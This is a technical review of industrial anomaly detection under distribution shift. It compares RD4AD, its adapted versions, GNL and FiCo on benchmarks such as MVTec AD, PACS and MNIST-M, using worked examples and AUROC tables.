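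AeBAD-S, the part with still images, has 521 normal training images and 1,639 test images. *NFAD* counts 689 test images under the same conditions as in training, 305 with a different background, 273 with different illumination and 372 from a different view. *ShiftSplit-AD* counts 490 normal test images and 1,149 with defects: ablation (169), breakdown (329), fracture (389) or grooves (262). Anomalies therefore make up 70% of the test set, whereas an inspector would see mostly normal blades. This proportion doesn't affect AUROC, but it does affect the area under the precision-recall curve, which *ShiftSplit-AD* also reports. A detector that scored images at random would reach about 70% on that measure. A second part, AeBAD-V, consists of video frames with several blades in each.

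Outside the factory, variation in the items themselves can be harder still. *Kaputt* (Hofer, 2025) presents a large dataset of damaged and undamaged goods in many poses. None of the anomaly detectors or general vision-language models tested there exceeded an AUROC of 56.96%. Typical difficulties were a hole that is only printed on a product, and soft items that crease without being damaged. There are no scores for the same detectors on the same goods in a fixed pose, so the result does not measure the effect of a shift. The detectors also had few undamaged examples of each item to learn from, which probably accounts for part of the failure.

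## Why do generalisation methods from classification help so little?

Image classifiers also lose accuracy under new lighting and styles, and researchers have developed many OOD generalisation methods to reduce this loss. Most of these methods need labels that a detector's training data lack. Cao and colleagues added four of the others to RD4AD, singly and in two combinations, and on average none of the resulting detectors handled shifted data noticeably better than RD4AD alone.

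### What labels contribute

Suppose a classifier has to tell bolts from nuts using two measurements per photograph, one of shape and one of hue. Bolts have shape 0 and nuts shape 1. Warm light gives hue 0 and cold light hue 1. The training data contain four kinds of photograph:

| Shape | Hue | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Bolt |
| 0 | 1 | Bolt |
| 1 | 0 | Nut |
| 1 | 1 | Nut |

The labels depend only on shape, so a least-squares fit to them gives shape a weight of 1 and hue a weight of exactly 0.

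A detector trained only on undamaged bolts under warm light has data from only the first row of the table, where every example has the same label, so it has no basis for giving shape more weight than hue.

Labels also keep a classifier from ignoring too much. If it ignored shape, it would get half the photographs wrong, and training would correct it. A detector can fit its normal images perfectly without using shape, so it could lose the ability to detect deformed bolts without its training loss showing the problem.

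### Which families need which labels

Cao and colleagues sort the generalisation methods by whether they need class or domain labels. A domain is roughly what the other literature calls an environment. The table also includes invariant risk minimisation, which they don't discuss.

| Family | What it does in classification | What it usually needs | With normal images from one environment |
|---|---|---|---|
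| Domain alignment | Makes features from different environments statistically alike | Environment labels, and class labels to keep the features informative | There is nothing to align with |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every environment | Class and environment labels | Answering "normal" every time is already optimal |
| Meta-learning | Rehearses a shift by training on some environments and testing on another | Several environments and class labels | There is no environment to hold out |
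| Disentanglement | Encodes content and style separately | Class labels for content, environment labels for style | Nothing shows which feature belongs where |
| Augmentation | Adds variety to the training images or their features | Often no labels | Usable |
| Self-supervised tasks | Adds a puzzle whose answer comes from the image itself | No labels | Usable |

Invariant risk minimisation shows why collecting more environments would not be enough. Let $R_e(\Phi)$ be the classification loss of a network $\Phi$ in environment $e$, and let $w$ be a number that rescales the network's output. The usual form of the method minimises

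$$\sum_e \left( R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\left\|\nabla_w R_e(w\,\Phi)\big|_{w=1}\right\|^2\right).$$

The gradient is zero in an environment when rescaling the network's output would not improve the loss there. If hue predicts "nut" strongly in one factory and weakly in another, a network that relies on hue cannot have zero gradient in both, so the penalty pushes it towards shape. With only normal images, a network that always outputs "normal" with complete confidence has zero loss and zero gradient everywhere, so the penalty cannot push it towards shape, however many factories supply images.

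Domain alignment has a similar weakness, since a network that gives every image the same features aligns all environments perfectly. In classification, the class labels prevent this. A detector needs another safeguard, as Deep SVDD does. With one, environment labels can still be useful without anomaly labels, and Carvalho and colleagues' regularisation for tissue slides uses them this way.

### How AugMix, MixStyle, EFDM and Jigsaw work

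**AugMix** distorts an image in several ways and blends the results. In its standard form, it makes three copies and passes each one through a chain of one to three randomly chosen operations, such as rotating, shearing, shifting or reducing the number of colour levels. It averages the three distorted copies $c_i(x)$ with random weights $w_i$ that sum to 1, and then blends this average with the original image:

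$$x_{\text{aug}}=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,c_i(x),\qquad 0\le m\le 1.$$

AugMix's blending adds variety while usually keeping the object recognisable. AugMix also trains a classifier with a consistency loss, which penalises differences between the classifier's class probabilities for the original image and for two augmented versions. RD4AD has no class probabilities, so it can't use this loss directly. Cao and colleagues applied the distortions at severity 3 during training and describe no substitute for the consistency loss in this baseline.

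**MixStyle** works on features inside the network. In early layers, the mean and standard deviation of a feature channel mostly reflect style, such as colour and contrast, while the spatial pattern of its values reflects the objects. MixStyle keeps one image's pattern and blends its statistics with those of another training image. For a channel $f$ of the first image and $g$ of the second, with $\lambda$ drawn at random between 0 and 1,

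$$f'=\sigma_{\text{mix}}\frac{f-\mu(f)}{\sigma(f)}+\mu_{\text{mix}},$$

where

$$\mu_{\text{mix}}=\lambda\mu(f)+(1-\lambda)\mu(g),\qquad \sigma_{\text{mix}}=\lambda\sigma(f)+(1-\lambda)\sigma(g).$$

**EFDM**, or exact feature distribution matching, blends the whole distribution of values instead of two summary statistics. It sorts the values of two channels and blends the smallest with the smallest, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on. If one channel has the values (1, 5, 2) and the other has 10, 20 and 60, an equal blend gives (5.5, 32.5, 11). The largest value stays in the middle position, so the first channel keeps its pattern while its distribution changes. As a generalisation method, EFDM creates new styles during training. GNL applies the same operation to test images to pull them towards the training style.

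Cao and colleagues applied MixStyle and EFDM in the first two layers of RD4AD's encoder, which is the frozen teacher. A classifier trained with these methods can learn to ignore the blended styles because the class label stays the same. In RD4AD, only the embedding and the student are trained, and if they have to reproduce the teacher's altered features, they learn to reproduce the style too.

**Jigsaw** cuts an image into tiles, usually three by three, shuffles them into one of a fixed set of orders, and trains the network to identify the order. Classifiers train on this as a side task, in the hope that solving it requires learning how parts fit together, which changes less than colour or texture when the style changes. Cao and colleagues attached the puzzle to the bottleneck between RD4AD's teacher and student.

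### What the adapted detectors achieved

The values below are AUROC in per cent. The last column is an unweighted average over twelve shifted conditions: four corruptions each of MVTec AD and CIFAR-10, MNIST-M with one normal digit, and the three other styles in PACS.

| Detector | MVTec AD | With contrast change | With noise | MNIST-M | PACS photos | PACS sketches | Average, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
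| RD4AD | 98.6 | 94.1 | 90.1 | 58.1 | 81.5 | 55.1 | 73.4 |
| + AugMix | 96.3 | 94.5 | 91.0 | 59.6 | 76.4 | 57.9 | 72.8 |
| + MixStyle | 98.6 | 94.5 | 88.9 | 57.2 | 78.2 | 54.9 | 73.0 |
| + EFDM | 98.6 | 94.8 | 89.3 | 57.2 | 78.5 | 55.6 | 73.1 |
| + AugMix and MixStyle | 96.8 | 94.6 | 90.1 | 58.9 | 76.1 | 55.8 | 73.3 |
| + AugMix and EFDM | 97.0 | 95.2 | 90.2 | 58.9 | 77.3 | 56.7 | 73.4 |
| + Jigsaw | 74.0 | 67.9 | 72.6 | 58.5 | 62.2 | 62.2 | 63.2 |

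On average, the best adapted version only matches unmodified RD4AD. Gains on one kind of shift mostly come with losses on another, and every adapted version does worse on ordinary PACS photographs. AugMix improves results by 0.9 points on noisy MVTec AD images but lowers them by 2.3 points on clean images and 3.5 on blurred ones. On MNIST-M, AugMix scores 59.6%, which is the best result of any adapted version but still close to chance.

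RD4AD already scores high on the MVTec AD corruptions, which leaves little room for improvement there. That can't explain the results on MNIST-M or PACS, or under stronger contrast changes on MVTec AD, where the versions with AugMix and EFDM lost about as much as RD4AD did.

### Do uniform training data leave nothing to mix?

Cao and colleagues argue that the methods enrich the training data from its own distribution, and that normal images are too uniform for this to produce anything new. The arithmetic of MixStyle supports this, because $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and so a blended mean always lies between two existing means. If a channel's mean is between 5.0 and 5.2 in every training image and the cold lamp raises it to 8, no blended mean can exceed 5.2. EFDM has the same limit at each position in the sorted list.

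The results on MVTec AD fit this account. MixStyle stays within 1.3 points of RD4AD on the clean images and under all four corruptions, and EFDM stays within 0.9. On noisy zipper images, RD4AD falls to 55.4%, while MixStyle scores 53.6% and EFDM 56.0%.

These methods need variety in style, so more variety among normal items doesn't necessarily help. In the harder MNIST test, the normal class contains all five even digits, yet MixStyle reaches only 52.1% on MNIST-M and EFDM 52.4%, against RD4AD's 51.7%. All the training digits are still grey strokes on a plain background. The photographs in PACS differ much more in lighting and surroundings, but blending two photographs is unlikely to give the feature statistics of a pencil sketch. In classification, researchers usually train on three of PACS's four styles and test on the fourth, so a method that mixes styles has three to mix.

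This explanation doesn't fit AugMix, whose distortions come from a fixed list and don't depend on how varied the training images are. AugMix does produce useful variety for some products, raising AUROC from 55.4% to 90.4% on noisy zipper images and from 76.4% to 86.6% on noisy pill images. But the average over all fifteen products rises by less than a point, so the fourteen products other than zippers must have lost about 1.6 points each on average, even with the gain on pills included. A lack of new images therefore can't be the main problem with AugMix.

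### Do some augmentations create anomalies?

Cao and colleagues also argue that generalisation methods can produce unwanted anomalies, which then enter training as if they were normal. This argument fits AugMix better. A transistor shifted to one side is still a transistor to a classifier, but an inspector may count it as a defect, and MVTec AD includes misplaced transistors among its anomalies. A student that has learned to reproduce shifted transistors is less likely to fail on a misplaced one.

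AugMix also lowers AUROC on clean images, from 96.3% to 91.9% on transistors and from 96.2% to 87.2% on cables. GNL uses a version of AugMix that omits shearing and shifting to avoid creating anomalies, and it scores 97.5% and 96.8% on these two products. But GNL also uses different loss functions and adjusts test images, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of omitting those operations. Running the plain AugMix baseline without shearing and shifting would isolate it, but the paper reports no such run.

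Jigsaw creates anomalies much more directly, since a shuffled object is usually a broken one. Textures are the exception, because carpet cut into tiles and shuffled is still mostly carpet. With Jigsaw, the detector still scores 93.8% on clean leather and stays above 94% on carpet under every corruption, but it scores only 55.2% on clean pills and 53.8% on clean screws. To recognise shuffled pills, the bottleneck must retain information about abnormal arrangements of parts, but RD4AD relies on it discarding that information. The digits don't fit this explanation. Shuffling a digit also breaks it, yet Jigsaw leaves the result on clean MNIST unchanged at 98.9%.

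Jigsaw's one large gain, from 55.1% to 62.2% on PACS sketches, is also doubtful. It comes from three of the seven classes:

| Normal class, tested on sketches | RD4AD | RD4AD + Jigsaw | f-AnoGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guitar | 49.5 | 95.7 | 96.9 |
| House | 61.7 | 88.3 | 94.2 |
| Person | 59.5 | 77.9 | 93.2 |
| Giraffe | 46.7 | 46.8 | 51.8 |
| Elephant | 61.2 | 47.8 | 34.1 |
| Horse | 53.2 | 40.1 | 33.3 |
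| Dog | 53.6 | 38.4 | 42.9 |

The same version of RD4AD scores only 55.6% when guitars are normal and the test images are photographs, so it can hardly have learned what a guitar looks like. f-AnoGAN works quite differently but does well on the same three classes and badly on most of the others. Perhaps both detectors score sketches largely by something simple, such as how much drawing is on the page. Simple outlines would then get low anomaly scores whichever class was normal.

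### How fair was the comparison?

Cao and colleagues tested four methods on one base detector, and two of them, MixStyle and EFDM, are closely related. A detector that trains its own features instead of relying on a frozen teacher might benefit more from these methods. The researchers also kept RD4AD's training settings for the adapted versions, but they set GNL's blending strength to 0.9 for the digits instead of the 0.5 they used elsewhere.

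Each figure is an average over three runs, with no measure of spread. The version with AugMix and MixStyle scores 96.8% on clean MVTec AD images and 98.7% on blurred copies of them, so differences of a point or two are weak evidence. This uncertainty doesn't change the conclusion that these methods bring no large general gain, but it probably makes the ranking among AugMix, MixStyle and EFDM unreliable.

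It is also unclear whether every method faced the same limits on augmentation. On MVTec AD and CIFAR-10, Cao and colleagues removed brightness and contrast changes from the AugMix baseline because the test data contain corruptions of the same kind. This rule is sensible, but they don't say that GNL followed it. In describing GNL, they give shearing and shifting as examples of what they removed and don't mention brightness or contrast. The contrast adjustment that Liao and colleagues object to in GNL's training is AutoContrast, which stretches an image's range of intensities.

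This restriction may not have put the AugMix baseline at a disadvantage. AugMix's standard list includes AutoContrast separately from contrast adjustment, so the baseline may have kept it too, though this is unclear from the paper. On PACS and the digits, the baseline had its full set of operations and still gained little, so the restriction can't explain those results.

The more severe corruptions in Liao and colleagues' tests give some idea of how much the overlap helps GNL. On MVTec AD at severity 5, GNL beats RD4AD by 24.5 points under changed contrast, but only by 5 to 7 points under noise, blur and changed brightness. This pattern would be expected if training with AutoContrast prepared GNL for changes in contrast. On RealIAD, which covers 30 kinds of product, GNL leads by only 4.7 points under changed contrast, compared with 12.2 under noise. Training on a related augmentation therefore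 doesn't guarantee a large gain.

Later work has repeated parts of the 2023 study, but not the versions with AugMix, MixStyle, EFDM or Jigsaw, which matter most here. Chen and colleagues reran GNL and got an average of 96.4% over the five MVTec AD conditions, close to the published 97.0%, but did not rerun RD4AD. Liao and colleagues reran both detectors. The instructions with Cao and colleagues' code cover only GNL's training and inference, so anyone checking the adapted versions may have to rebuild them. *Robust AD* (Pemula, Zhang and Dabeer, 2025) provides better data for this check, with defect images recorded under controlled real changes in lighting, pose and background.

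## How can a detector learn to ignore style from normal images alone?

RD4AD with plain AugMix treats a distorted image as another normal image, so the student learns to reproduce the distortion along with the object. GNL, Cao and colleagues' method, also distorts the training images with AugMix, but trains the student to give the same output with or without the distortion. At test time, it shifts each new image's features towards those of a normal training image. FiCo builds on GNL and is designed to correct a mismatch that remains between the teacher and student.

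### Training the student to ignore distortions

GNL keeps RD4AD's architecture. For each normal image $x$, it makes $N=2$ distorted copies, $x'_1$ and $x'_2$, using AugMix with shearing and shifting removed. Cao and colleagues don't list rotation among the removed operations, although a part mounted at an angle can be as defective as one mounted off-centre.

Write $\phi(x)$ for the code at the bottleneck and $\omega(\phi(x))$ for the shallow features, such as colour and texture, that the student's last block rebuilds from it. Two losses compare each distorted copy with the original, one at the bottleneck and one at the last block:

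$$\mathcal{L}_{abs}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}_{sim}\big(\phi(x),\phi(x'_k)\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{lowf}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}_{sim}\big(\omega(\phi(x)),\omega(\phi(x'_k))\big).$$

$\mathcal{L}_{sim}$ is based on cosine similarity, like RD4AD's own loss. The full training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=0.9\,\mathcal{L}_{ori}+0.05\,\mathcal{L}_{abs}+0.05\,\mathcal{L}_{lowf},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{ori}$ is RD4AD's reconstruction loss. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix computes $\mathcal{L}_{ori}$ on the original image only, so the student never has to reproduce the teacher's features of a distorted image.

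The reconstruction loss also keeps the bottleneck from giving every image the same code, because the student then couldn't rebuild the features that differ between normal images. This protection is weaker when normal images differ less. If all the training brackets look alike, the student can keep $\mathcal{L}_{ori}$ fairly low by producing the features of an average bracket, so the code needs to hold very little information about any particular one.

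The loss at the last block, $\mathcal{L}_{lowf}$, penalises differences between the codes that the student would turn into colour or texture. The student receives only the code, so this loss would be redundant if the codes were identical, but in practice they only come close to each other.

### Why an invariant student is not enough

Suppose this training succeeds completely. Write $T(x)$ for the teacher's features and $S(x)$ for the student's output. For a normal image, $S(x)=T(x)$, and for a distorted copy of it, $S(x')=S(x)$. The anomaly score of the copy depends on the distance between teacher and student, which is

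$$d\big(T(x'),S(x')\big)=d\big(T(x'),T(x)\big).$$

This is how far the distortion moved the teacher's features. The teacher is frozen and its features still change under the new lamp, while the student's output no longer does, so the defect-free bracket keeps its high score. The score could be higher than RD4AD's, because RD4AD's student can preserve some of a new style and so reproduce part of the teacher's features.

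The training losses still improve AUROC, plausibly because they make the student's errors more regular. RD4AD's bottleneck can turn an image under a new lamp into a code unlike any in training, and the student may rebuild almost anything from it. GNL's student should rebuild something close to a normal bracket. The remaining difference is then mostly the lamp's effect, which is similar for sound and defective brackets, plus the effect of any defect. This is enough to rank brackets correctly under one lamp, but the scores still shift from one lamp to another.

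### Matching a test image to a normal one

The other half of GNL applies a sorting operation, EFDM, to the teacher's features. In *Exact Feature Distribution Matching for Arbitrary Style Transfer and Domain Generalization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) developed EFDM for style transfer and for training classifiers. In their visualisation, skewness alone separates photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, so mean and standard deviation miss part of the style.

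Zhang and colleagues switch the blending off for testing, whereas GNL uses it only then. This suits a frozen teacher, whose features can still be corrected when a test image arrives. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a random normal image from the training set to go with the test image.
2. Pass both through the first block of the teacher.
3. In each feature channel, sort the values of both images and blend them by rank, giving the normal image's values the weight $\alpha$.
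4. Pass the blended features through the second block and blend the result in the same way.
5. Run the third block without further blending, and compute the anomaly score from all three sets of features as in RD4AD.

If $\mathcal{C}_{\tau_i}$ is the $i$-th smallest value of the test channel and $\mathcal{V}_{\kappa_i}$ the $i$-th smallest of the normal one, the third step is

$$\mathcal{C}_{\tau_i}\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{C}_{\tau_i}+\alpha\,\mathcal{V}_{\kappa_i}.$$

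Suppose a test channel has the values (3, 9, 5), a normal channel has (0, 1, 2), and $\alpha=0.5$. The sorted test values are 3, 5 and 9. Blending them with 0, 1 and 2 gives 1.5, 3 and 5.5, and putting each result back in the position of its original test value gives (1.5, 5.5, 3). The spatial pattern remains, but the average has moved from 5.67 to 3.33, halfway to the normal image's average of 1.

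If a lamp raises every value in a channel by $\delta$ and the two images are otherwise alike, blending reduces the rise to $(1-\alpha)\delta$. Half of the rise remains at GNL's usual setting of $\alpha = 0.5$, and a tenth at the 0.9 used for the digits. The second round of blending reduces the rise again, but the two reductions don't simply multiply because the layers between them are not linear.

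Sorting works best when the shift preserves the order of values within a channel. Noise widens the spread of those values and also changes their order, so a position that should hold a low value may hold a high one. Matching narrows the spread but doesn't restore the order.

Tied values cause a smaller problem. In a toy example from Zhang and colleagues, two positions that both hold 0.10 come out as 0.30 and 0.40, because each has its own place in the sorted list. Networks that set negative values to zero produce many ties. A featureless region of the test image can therefore pick up variation from the normal image at arbitrary positions.

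The random choice of partner also makes the anomaly score random, so the same bracket can get different scores on two passes. Cao and colleagues argue that any training image can serve as the partner because normal images are so alike. This is reasonable for brackets on a plain background and less so for photographs of dogs. Averaging the score over several partners would make it more consistent but would take more computation. With one partner, GNL takes 0.036 seconds per image on the dog class of PACS, compared with 0.028 for RD4AD, and a training epoch takes 7.3 seconds instead of 2.6.

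### What matching does to an anomaly

A defect can change the distribution of feature values too, and the sorting step has no means of telling whether a high value came from a lamp or a scratch. Suppose a channel holds (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) on a clean surface and (1, 1, 9, 1, 1) on a scratched one. Blending the scratched image with a clean one has this effect:

| Weight of the normal image, $\alpha$ | Scratched position after blending | Excess over the clean surface |
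|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The scratch shrinks by the same fraction as a uniform rise caused by a lamp. This hurts the ranking of items because blending one normal image with another leaves most of the ordinary variation between positions intact, so the scratch becomes fainter relative to that variation. The ranking would not suffer if everything else in the image shrank by the same fraction.

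If a part is in the wrong place, the normal channel might be (1, 9, 1, 1, 1) and the test channel (1, 1, 1, 9, 1). Both contain the same values, so blending leaves the test channel unchanged for any $\alpha$. Matching should therefore be fairly safe for wrong shapes and misplaced components, and riskier for stains and scratches. The worst case is a fault that discolours the whole surface, because it can change the distribution in the same way as a new lamp.

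Measurements in *NFAD* suggest that the overlap is large. On MVTec AD, lighting and background changes moved features mainly within a 32-dimensional subspace, which also contained 64% of the squared length of the average difference between defective and normal patches. A random subspace of that size would contain about 4%. These figures come from a different pretrained network and a different way of removing nuisance, so they don't measure GNL's losses, but they make it unlikely that matching removes only style.

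GNL's results on clean images of screws may be an example, since AUROC drops from 98.4% with RD4AD to 93.5% with GNL. But the same GNL model reaches 97.9% on artificially brightened screws, so some of that drop is probably instability. Running GNL on MVTec AD with and without matching would be the cleanest test, but Cao and colleagues report this comparison only for PACS. There, matching alone lowers RD4AD's score on photographs by only 0.4 points. The anomalies in PACS are whole objects of the wrong class, and matching mostly preserves their shapes.

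### How much GNL gains

The table shows AUROC in per cent for the twelve shifted conditions in the 2023 benchmark. The third column gives the best result among the other nine detectors compared: Deep SVDD, f-AnoGAN, KDAD and the six adapted versions of RD4AD.

| Test condition | RD4AD | Best of the others | GNL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD, brightness | 96.5 | 96.9 | 97.4 |
| MVTec AD, contrast | 94.1 | 95.2 | 97.5 |
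| MVTec AD, blur | 98.9 | 98.7 | 97.8 |
| MVTec AD, noise | 90.1 | 91.0 | 94.1 |
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 75.9 | 76.2 | 77.9 |
| CIFAR-10, contrast | 65.3 | 65.6 | 66.1 |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 66.7 | 66.9 | 64.0 |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 58.8 | 58.0 | 61.5 |
| MNIST-M, one normal digit | 58.1 | 59.6 | 70.9 |
| PACS, art | 61.1 | 62.9 | 65.6 |
| PACS, cartoons | 60.3 | 63.2 | 68.0 |
| PACS, sketches | 55.1 | 63.8 | 62.4 |

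GNL comes first in nine of the twelve rows and averages 76.9%, against 73.4% for RD4AD. In their introduction, Cao and colleagues claim an advantage of over 10% on data with various distribution shifts, but the tables support this only for MNIST-M with one normal digit, where GNL leads RD4AD by 12.8 points and its closest competitor by 11.3. Its next largest lead over RD4AD is 7.6 points, on cartoons. They also claim a lead of at least 5% over all competitors on art and cartoons, but the table shows leads of 2.7 and 4.8 points, respectively.

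The gain on MNIST-M is the most convincing of these results. It appears for every choice of normal digit, from 8.7 points for the digit 8 to 17.2 for the digit 9, so it isn't due to just a few classes. But a detector that scores 70.9% is still poor. In the harder variant, where all even digits are normal, GNL reaches 58.5%, compared with 51.7% for RD4AD.

On noisy MVTec AD images the gain is much less even. GNL's lead over RD4AD averages four points across the fifteen products, and nearly nine tenths of it comes from three of them:

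| Product, with noise | RD4AD | RD4AD + AugMix | GNL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zipper | 55.4 | 90.4 | 86.3 |
| Bottle | 83.3 | 91.2 | 97.8 |
| Pill | 76.4 | 86.6 | 84.2 |

Plain AugMix does better than GNL on two of these products. But at least under noise, GNL keeps such gains without AugMix's losses elsewhere. GNL has losses too, scoring 3.4 points below RD4AD on noisy metal nuts.

Blur is the only corruption on which GNL does worse than RD4AD in both datasets. Blurring should narrow the range of values in channels that respond to fine texture, and matching stretches that range again, which may amplify faint irregularities on a defect-free surface. RD4AD's performance does not drop under blur on MVTec AD, so any effect GNL has there can only be harmful.

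f-AnoGAN's lead on sketches means little, because it comes entirely from guitars, houses and people. GNL beats it on each of the other four classes, with 59% to 70%, though GNL is itself below chance on guitars, at 45.3%.

On unshifted data, AUROC falls slightly on three datasets, by 0.7 points on MVTec AD, 2.0 on MNIST and 2.3 on CIFAR-10. On PACS photographs it rises by 6.2 points, to 87.7%. Cao and colleagues attribute this rise to the variety within the photographs, which lets RD4AD overfit to one kind of scene. But KDAD scores 88.2% on the same photographs without any protection against shifts, so the 81.5% that RD4AD scores without the method may just be a weak baseline.

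Under contrast changes, GNL's AUROC on MVTec AD is stable up to severity 3 and still about 90% at severities 4 and 5, where RD4AD's drops steeply. However, this is the least independent test of GNL because the method trains with AutoContrast.

### Which half of GNL does the work?

Cao and colleagues added the parts of GNL to RD4AD separately and tested each version on PACS. The values are AUROC in per cent.

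| Version | Photos | Art | Cartoons | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RD4AD | 81.5 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 55.1 |
| With the bottleneck loss | 82.0 | 60.6 | 63.9 | 56.8 |
| With the last-block loss | 82.9 | 61.3 | 62.3 | 55.5 |
| With both losses | 85.7 | 62.3 | 65.6 | 57.1 |
| With matching only | 81.1 | 64.4 | 62.0 | 57.0 |
| Full GNL | 87.7 | 65.6 | 68.0 | 62.4 |

The two training losses account for most of the gain on photographs and cartoons, while matching accounts for most of it on art. On the three shifted styles, the losses together add 1.3 to 5.3 points. The paper's text puts their gain at 4% to 7%, which is closer to the full method's gain.

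On sketches, the losses alone add 2.1 points and matching alone adds 2.0, but together they add 7.3. That would make sense if an invariant student needs a teacher whose features have moved back towards the training style, but the evidence is thin because the sketch results are unstable. When Cao and colleagues raised the weights of the two losses in equal steps, without matching, AUROC on sketches was 60.0%, 57.1%, 58.6% and 56.8%. Changes of two or three points without a clear pattern could as easily come from the training run as from the method. The default weights gave the second-worst of the four results, so there is no sign that the researchers picked them to suit sketches.

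The strength of matching, $\alpha$, also has no single best value. Raising it improves results on art, makes little difference on photographs and cartoons, and helps on sketches only up to 0.4. Cao and colleagues recommend a middle value. An engineer who has only normal images taken under one lamp could not tune $\alpha$ this way, because tuning requires labelled items under the new lamp. But $\alpha$ is easy to change, since Cao and colleagues' released code has separate scripts for training and for inference with matching, and no other setting of the trained model depends on it.

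There is no such breakdown for the digits, where GNL gains most and the unusually high $\alpha$ of 0.9 might matter most. It is therefore unclear whether the student learned to ignore coloured backgrounds or matching removed them.

### How FiCo restores the missing style

Chen and colleagues presented FiCo at AAAI 2025. They object that when a student is trained to ignore style but its teacher still encodes it, the difference between their outputs reflects new lighting as well as the defect. Matching reduces this misalignment in GNL but does not eliminate it.

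In a simplified example with one feature, a sound bracket has the value 4, a new lamp adds 3, and a scratch adds 2. The student outputs 4 regardless of the lamp or the scratch. A perfect correction would add the lamp's 3 to the student's output before the comparison.

| Bracket | Teacher | Student | Difference | Difference after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, old lamp | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
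| Scratched, old lamp | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Sound, new lamp | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Scratched, new lamp | 9 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

Without the correction, a scratched bracket scores higher than a sound one under the same lamp, but a sound bracket under the new lamp scores higher than a scratched one under the old lamp. The correction removes this error, so one threshold works for both lamps.

FiCo uses two modules. The distribution-invariant filter trains the student's features to exclude everything abnormal, including both the new style and any defect. The distribution-specific compensation module then restores the style in the student's output so that it matches the teacher's features again. If the module restores only style, the defect is still missing from the output and stands out in the anomaly map.

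FiCo adds three losses to the usual reconstruction loss. One trains the compensation module, and another, based on mean squared error, trains the filter. The remaining one prevents what Chen and colleagues call normality collapse, in which the invariant features also lose information about normal appearance. GNL's similarity losses have the same weakness when the normal images are very uniform. The three losses have weights of 0.05, 0.02 and 1 on MVTec AD and CIFAR-10, and the second weight is 0.1 on PACS. FiCo uses the same distortions, number of distorted copies and blending strength as GNL.

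The compensation module stays in use at test time, because the final anomaly map compares the teacher's features with the compensated output. Chen and colleagues show maps from before and after compensation for two MVTec AD images under each of three conditions: unaltered, blurred and noisy. Before compensation, the maps highlight the defects and also areas that only the corruption changed. Afterwards, the highlighting is concentrated on the defects. These six examples illustrate the mechanism well, but they are too few to show how often it works.

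Deciding how much to restore is hard. In the example, compensating by 5 instead of 3 would make the scratched bracket under the new lamp look perfectly normal. The module learns only from normal images and distorted copies of them, so its training includes no cases where it must correct for a lamp but leave a scratch intact. Whether it does so depends on how much the two differ in the teacher's features, and the overlap measured in *NFAD* gives some reason for doubt.

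### How much FiCo adds

Chen and colleagues tested FiCo on three of the four collections and reran GNL for comparison. The table gives their average AUROC, in per cent, over all conditions in each collection, including the unaltered one.

| Detector | MVTec AD | CIFAR-10 | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 95.7 | 65.9 | 60.9 |
| RD4AD | 95.7 | 70.3 | 64.5 |
| RD++ | 94.5 | 69.3 | 68.6 |
| GNL, as published | 97.0 | 70.4 | 70.9 |
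| GNL, rerun | 96.4 | 70.3 | 69.7 |
| FiCo | 97.6 | 71.1 | 72.6 |

FiCo has the highest average in each column. It leads the rerun of GNL by 2.9 points on PACS and by about one point on the other two collections. Its leads over the published GNL results are smaller, at 1.7, 0.7 and 0.6 points. Most of the discrepancy between the two GNL results on PACS comes from sketches, where the rerun reached 58.1% and the published figure is 62.4%. This gap is not surprising, given how much GNL's sketch results moved when its loss weights changed. FiCo scores 62.3% on sketches, so whether it improves on GNL there depends on which GNL result is fairer. FiCo's lead is more secure on art and cartoons, where it beats the published figures by 2.0 and 2.9 points.

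Adding FiCo's parts one at a time to the rerun of GNL, also on PACS, shows the mechanism more clearly.

| Version | Photos | Art | Cartoons | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNL, rerun | 87.5 | 64.8 | 68.3 | 58.1 | 69.7 |
| With compensation | 88.2 | 64.2 | 69.0 | 59.2 | 70.1 |
| With compensation and filter | 89.5 | 65.5 | 70.5 | 61.6 | 71.7 |
| Full FiCo | 89.7 | 67.6 | 70.9 | 62.3 | 72.6 |

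Compensation, which addresses the misalignment directly, adds only half a point by itself. The filter adds another 1.6 points, and the loss against collapse adds a further 0.9, mostly on art. Compensation may still be useful, because it has less to restore when the filter hasn't stripped the style from the student's features. AUROC within one condition is also a poor measure of its benefit. In the bracket example, AUROC is 100% under either lamp with or without the correction, but the correction raises pooled AUROC from 75% to 100%. Chen and colleagues report neither AUROC over pooled conditions nor a false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold, so their results don't show the main benefit their argument implies.

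They plot the anomaly scores for four products, on unaltered and noisy images. FiCo gives normal items lower scores than GNL does, and its scores for normal items overlap less with its scores for anomalies. The smaller overlap is useful evidence in FiCo's favor on these products. Lower scores alone don't show an advantage, because an operator can set the threshold at any level. The scores for normal items need to stay stable when conditions change.

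On MVTec AD, PatchCore has no protection against shifts but averages 95.7%, within two points of FiCo's 97.6%. PatchCore is slightly better on unaltered images, at 99.1% against 98.8%, and trails FiCo by one to two points under brightness, blur and noise. Under noise it also roughly matches the rerun of GNL, at 93.9% against 93.7%. Most of FiCo's advantage over PatchCore comes from changed contrast, where it scores 97.9% against 92.1%. The AutoContrast that FiCo inherits from GNL may help there. Under blur, RD4AD has the best result of any detector in the comparison.

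On CIFAR-10, neither method improves much on RD4AD. The published GNL and unmodified RD4AD differ by 0.1 points on average, and FiCo gains 0.8 points over RD4AD but loses 4.1 on clean images. Chen and colleagues report in their abstract that FiCo outperforms other reverse-distillation methods on unshifted data, which is true for MVTec AD and PACS but not for CIFAR-10. They did not test FiCo on MNIST-M, where GNL improved most.

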